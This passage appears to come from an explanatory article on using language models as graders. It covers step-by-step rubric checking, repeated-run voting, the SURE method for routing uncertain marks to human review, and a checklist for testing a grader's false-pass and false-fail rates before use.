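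Checking one item at a time may help smaller models with long lists. On the biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, but that difference could easily be chance. Dev and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might handle the extra steps better.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In RAND's tests, an expert had already written the rubric, and the extra steps only rearranged or rewrote it. In *RefGrader*, Gemini's single-pass instructions had only a general scale, from "no progress" to "perfect", and the extra steps added a rubric. A developer who already has a good rubric for the task may therefore gain little from a longer process.

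### Repeated runs and human review

A model may give different marks to the same answer on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Each mark has three parts:

mark = deserved mark + shared bias + random error

Averaging n runs divides the standard deviation of the random error by √n but doesn't reduce the bias that all the runs share. Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10, and a generous grader's marks for it average 7 with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 20 runs will almost always be between 6.5 and 7.5, so the grader will look more reliable but still be two points too generous on average.

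Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make a grader more likely to pass flawed work. If a grader passes a particular flawed proof on 70% of runs, a vote of five runs passes it 84% of the time and a vote of 21 runs passes it 97%. Voting helps only with work that the grader usually judges correctly.

In Mahdavi and colleagues' tests, averaging repeated runs consistently improved only the version that gave more points to harder ideas. Chen and Wan's grading improved slightly when they took the most common result of five runs. They also used disagreement between the runs to decide which answers a person should check. Reviewing the least consistent 11% to 18% of answers would have caught around 40% of the marks that differed from both human graders' and missed the rest, because the runs were more consistent on those answers.

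Korthals and colleagues developed this idea into a method called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation). Three small models each marked the work of 46 students in an introductory programming course, grading every answer 20 times. The most common mark became the model's mark, and the share of runs that gave that mark measured the model's certainty. When certainty fell below 70%, a human mark replaced the model's. The researchers chose that threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four.

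The models tended to mark too low. The table shows the share of students whose final exam grade fell within the range the human graders gave, and how much marking time human graders would have saved.

| Grader | One run | Vote of 20 runs | Vote with human review | Time saved with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 22% | 11% | 54% | 44–48% |
| GPT-5 nano | 33% | 48% | 70% | 69–73% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59% | 76% | 80% | 80–83% |
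| All three combined | – | 48% | 85% | 45–46% |

Voting made GPT-4.1 nano's exam grades less accurate, as one would expect if it often made the same mistake. Across the assignments, voting by all three models still gave some students grades that were far too low, in one case by 3.2 points out of 10. With human review, no grade from the combined models was more than 0.4 points outside the human range.

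Combining different models helped mainly by showing which marks were doubtful. In a further test, GPT-5's vote put 78% of course grades within the human range, and human review raised this to 87%. GPT-5's repeated marks rarely differed, so people reviewed few of them. When Korthals and colleagues added two weaker models, the combined vote put only 24% of grades in range, but human review raised this to 96%. The weaker models' disagreements flagged answers that GPT-5 had confidently marked wrong. But people had to mark much more of the work, and the time saved fell from about 93% to 40%.

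These results make human review look somewhat better than it might be in practice. The researchers simulated it with marks from the same people whose grades defined the target range, so the reviewed marks were likely to fall within that range. A teacher outside that group, or one who had already seen the model's mark, might do worse.

The method would also miss a generous grader that fills in the same gap every time. When GPT-5 Mini gave full marks to an incomplete olympiad proof in all 16 attempts, its certainty was 100%. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

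### Checking a grader before use

An average mark or an agreement score can't show whether a remedy has made a grader better or only harsher. The following check can, and a teacher or developer can do it with a few hundred pieces of work:

1. Collect work of the kind the grader will assess, from both strong and weak authors, and have two experts mark it independently.
2. Make flawed copies of some sound answers. Delete a justification from one, insert a false step in another, and leave everything else unchanged.
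3. Include plenty of sound work that a suspicious grader might reject, such as short answers, informal ones and correct solutions that use an unusual method.
4. Run the exact model version and instructions that will be used later. Record the share of sound work it passes and the share of flawed work it fails.
5. Read the faults it alleges in sound work, and ask an expert whether they are real. Some may be errors that the experts missed, but the rest are inventions.
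6. Remove an item from the rubric and grade the work again. If the marks stay the same, the grader may not be using that item.
7. Keep some of the work aside until the instructions are final, because instructions written to fix particular mistakes will look best on the work that contained them.

For a grader that gives marks instead of a pass or fail, separate average errors for weak, middling and strong work can replace the two rates. They also show central tendency, the habit of giving marks too close to the middle, which an overall average would hide.

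Reporting both rates matters because graders err in different directions on the same task. *OSReward* (2026) compared models that judge computer-operating agents. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Two-thirds of all errors were passes given to unfinished tasks. But a smaller group of judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was strict and failed more of the successful work. A harsher prompt might help most of these judges but make the strict ones worse.

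Whether a stricter grader is worth using depends on how much of the work is flawed. Suppose that stricter instructions raise a grader's true negative rate from 50% to 75% but lower its true positive rate from 96% to 80%. The table shows the mistakes it would make on 1,000 pieces of work:

| | Original instructions | Stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flawed: wrongly passed | 50 | 25 |
| 100 flawed: wrongly failed | 36 | 180 |
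| 500 flawed: wrongly passed | 250 | 125 |
| 500 flawed: wrongly failed | 20 | 100 |

If a tenth of the work is flawed, the stricter instructions prevent 25 wrong passes and cause 144 more wrong failures. If half is flawed, they prevent 125 and cause 80. A hospital might accept the extra wrong failures in the first case to keep faulty notes out of its records, but a teacher marking practice exercises probably wouldn't. A developer who only wants to know the pass rate of a whole batch may not need stricter instructions, since the veto and the regression tested by Jain and colleagues correct that rate without fixing individual verdicts.

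Small samples can hide either kind of mistake. With 100 flawed answers and a true negative rate near 75%, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight or nine percentage points. A grader that finds no fault in 100 sound answers could still reject up to 3% of sound work, or 30 students in a course of 1,000. A model's standard can also shift between versions, as it did in Sunkavalli's audit, so each new version needs a new check.
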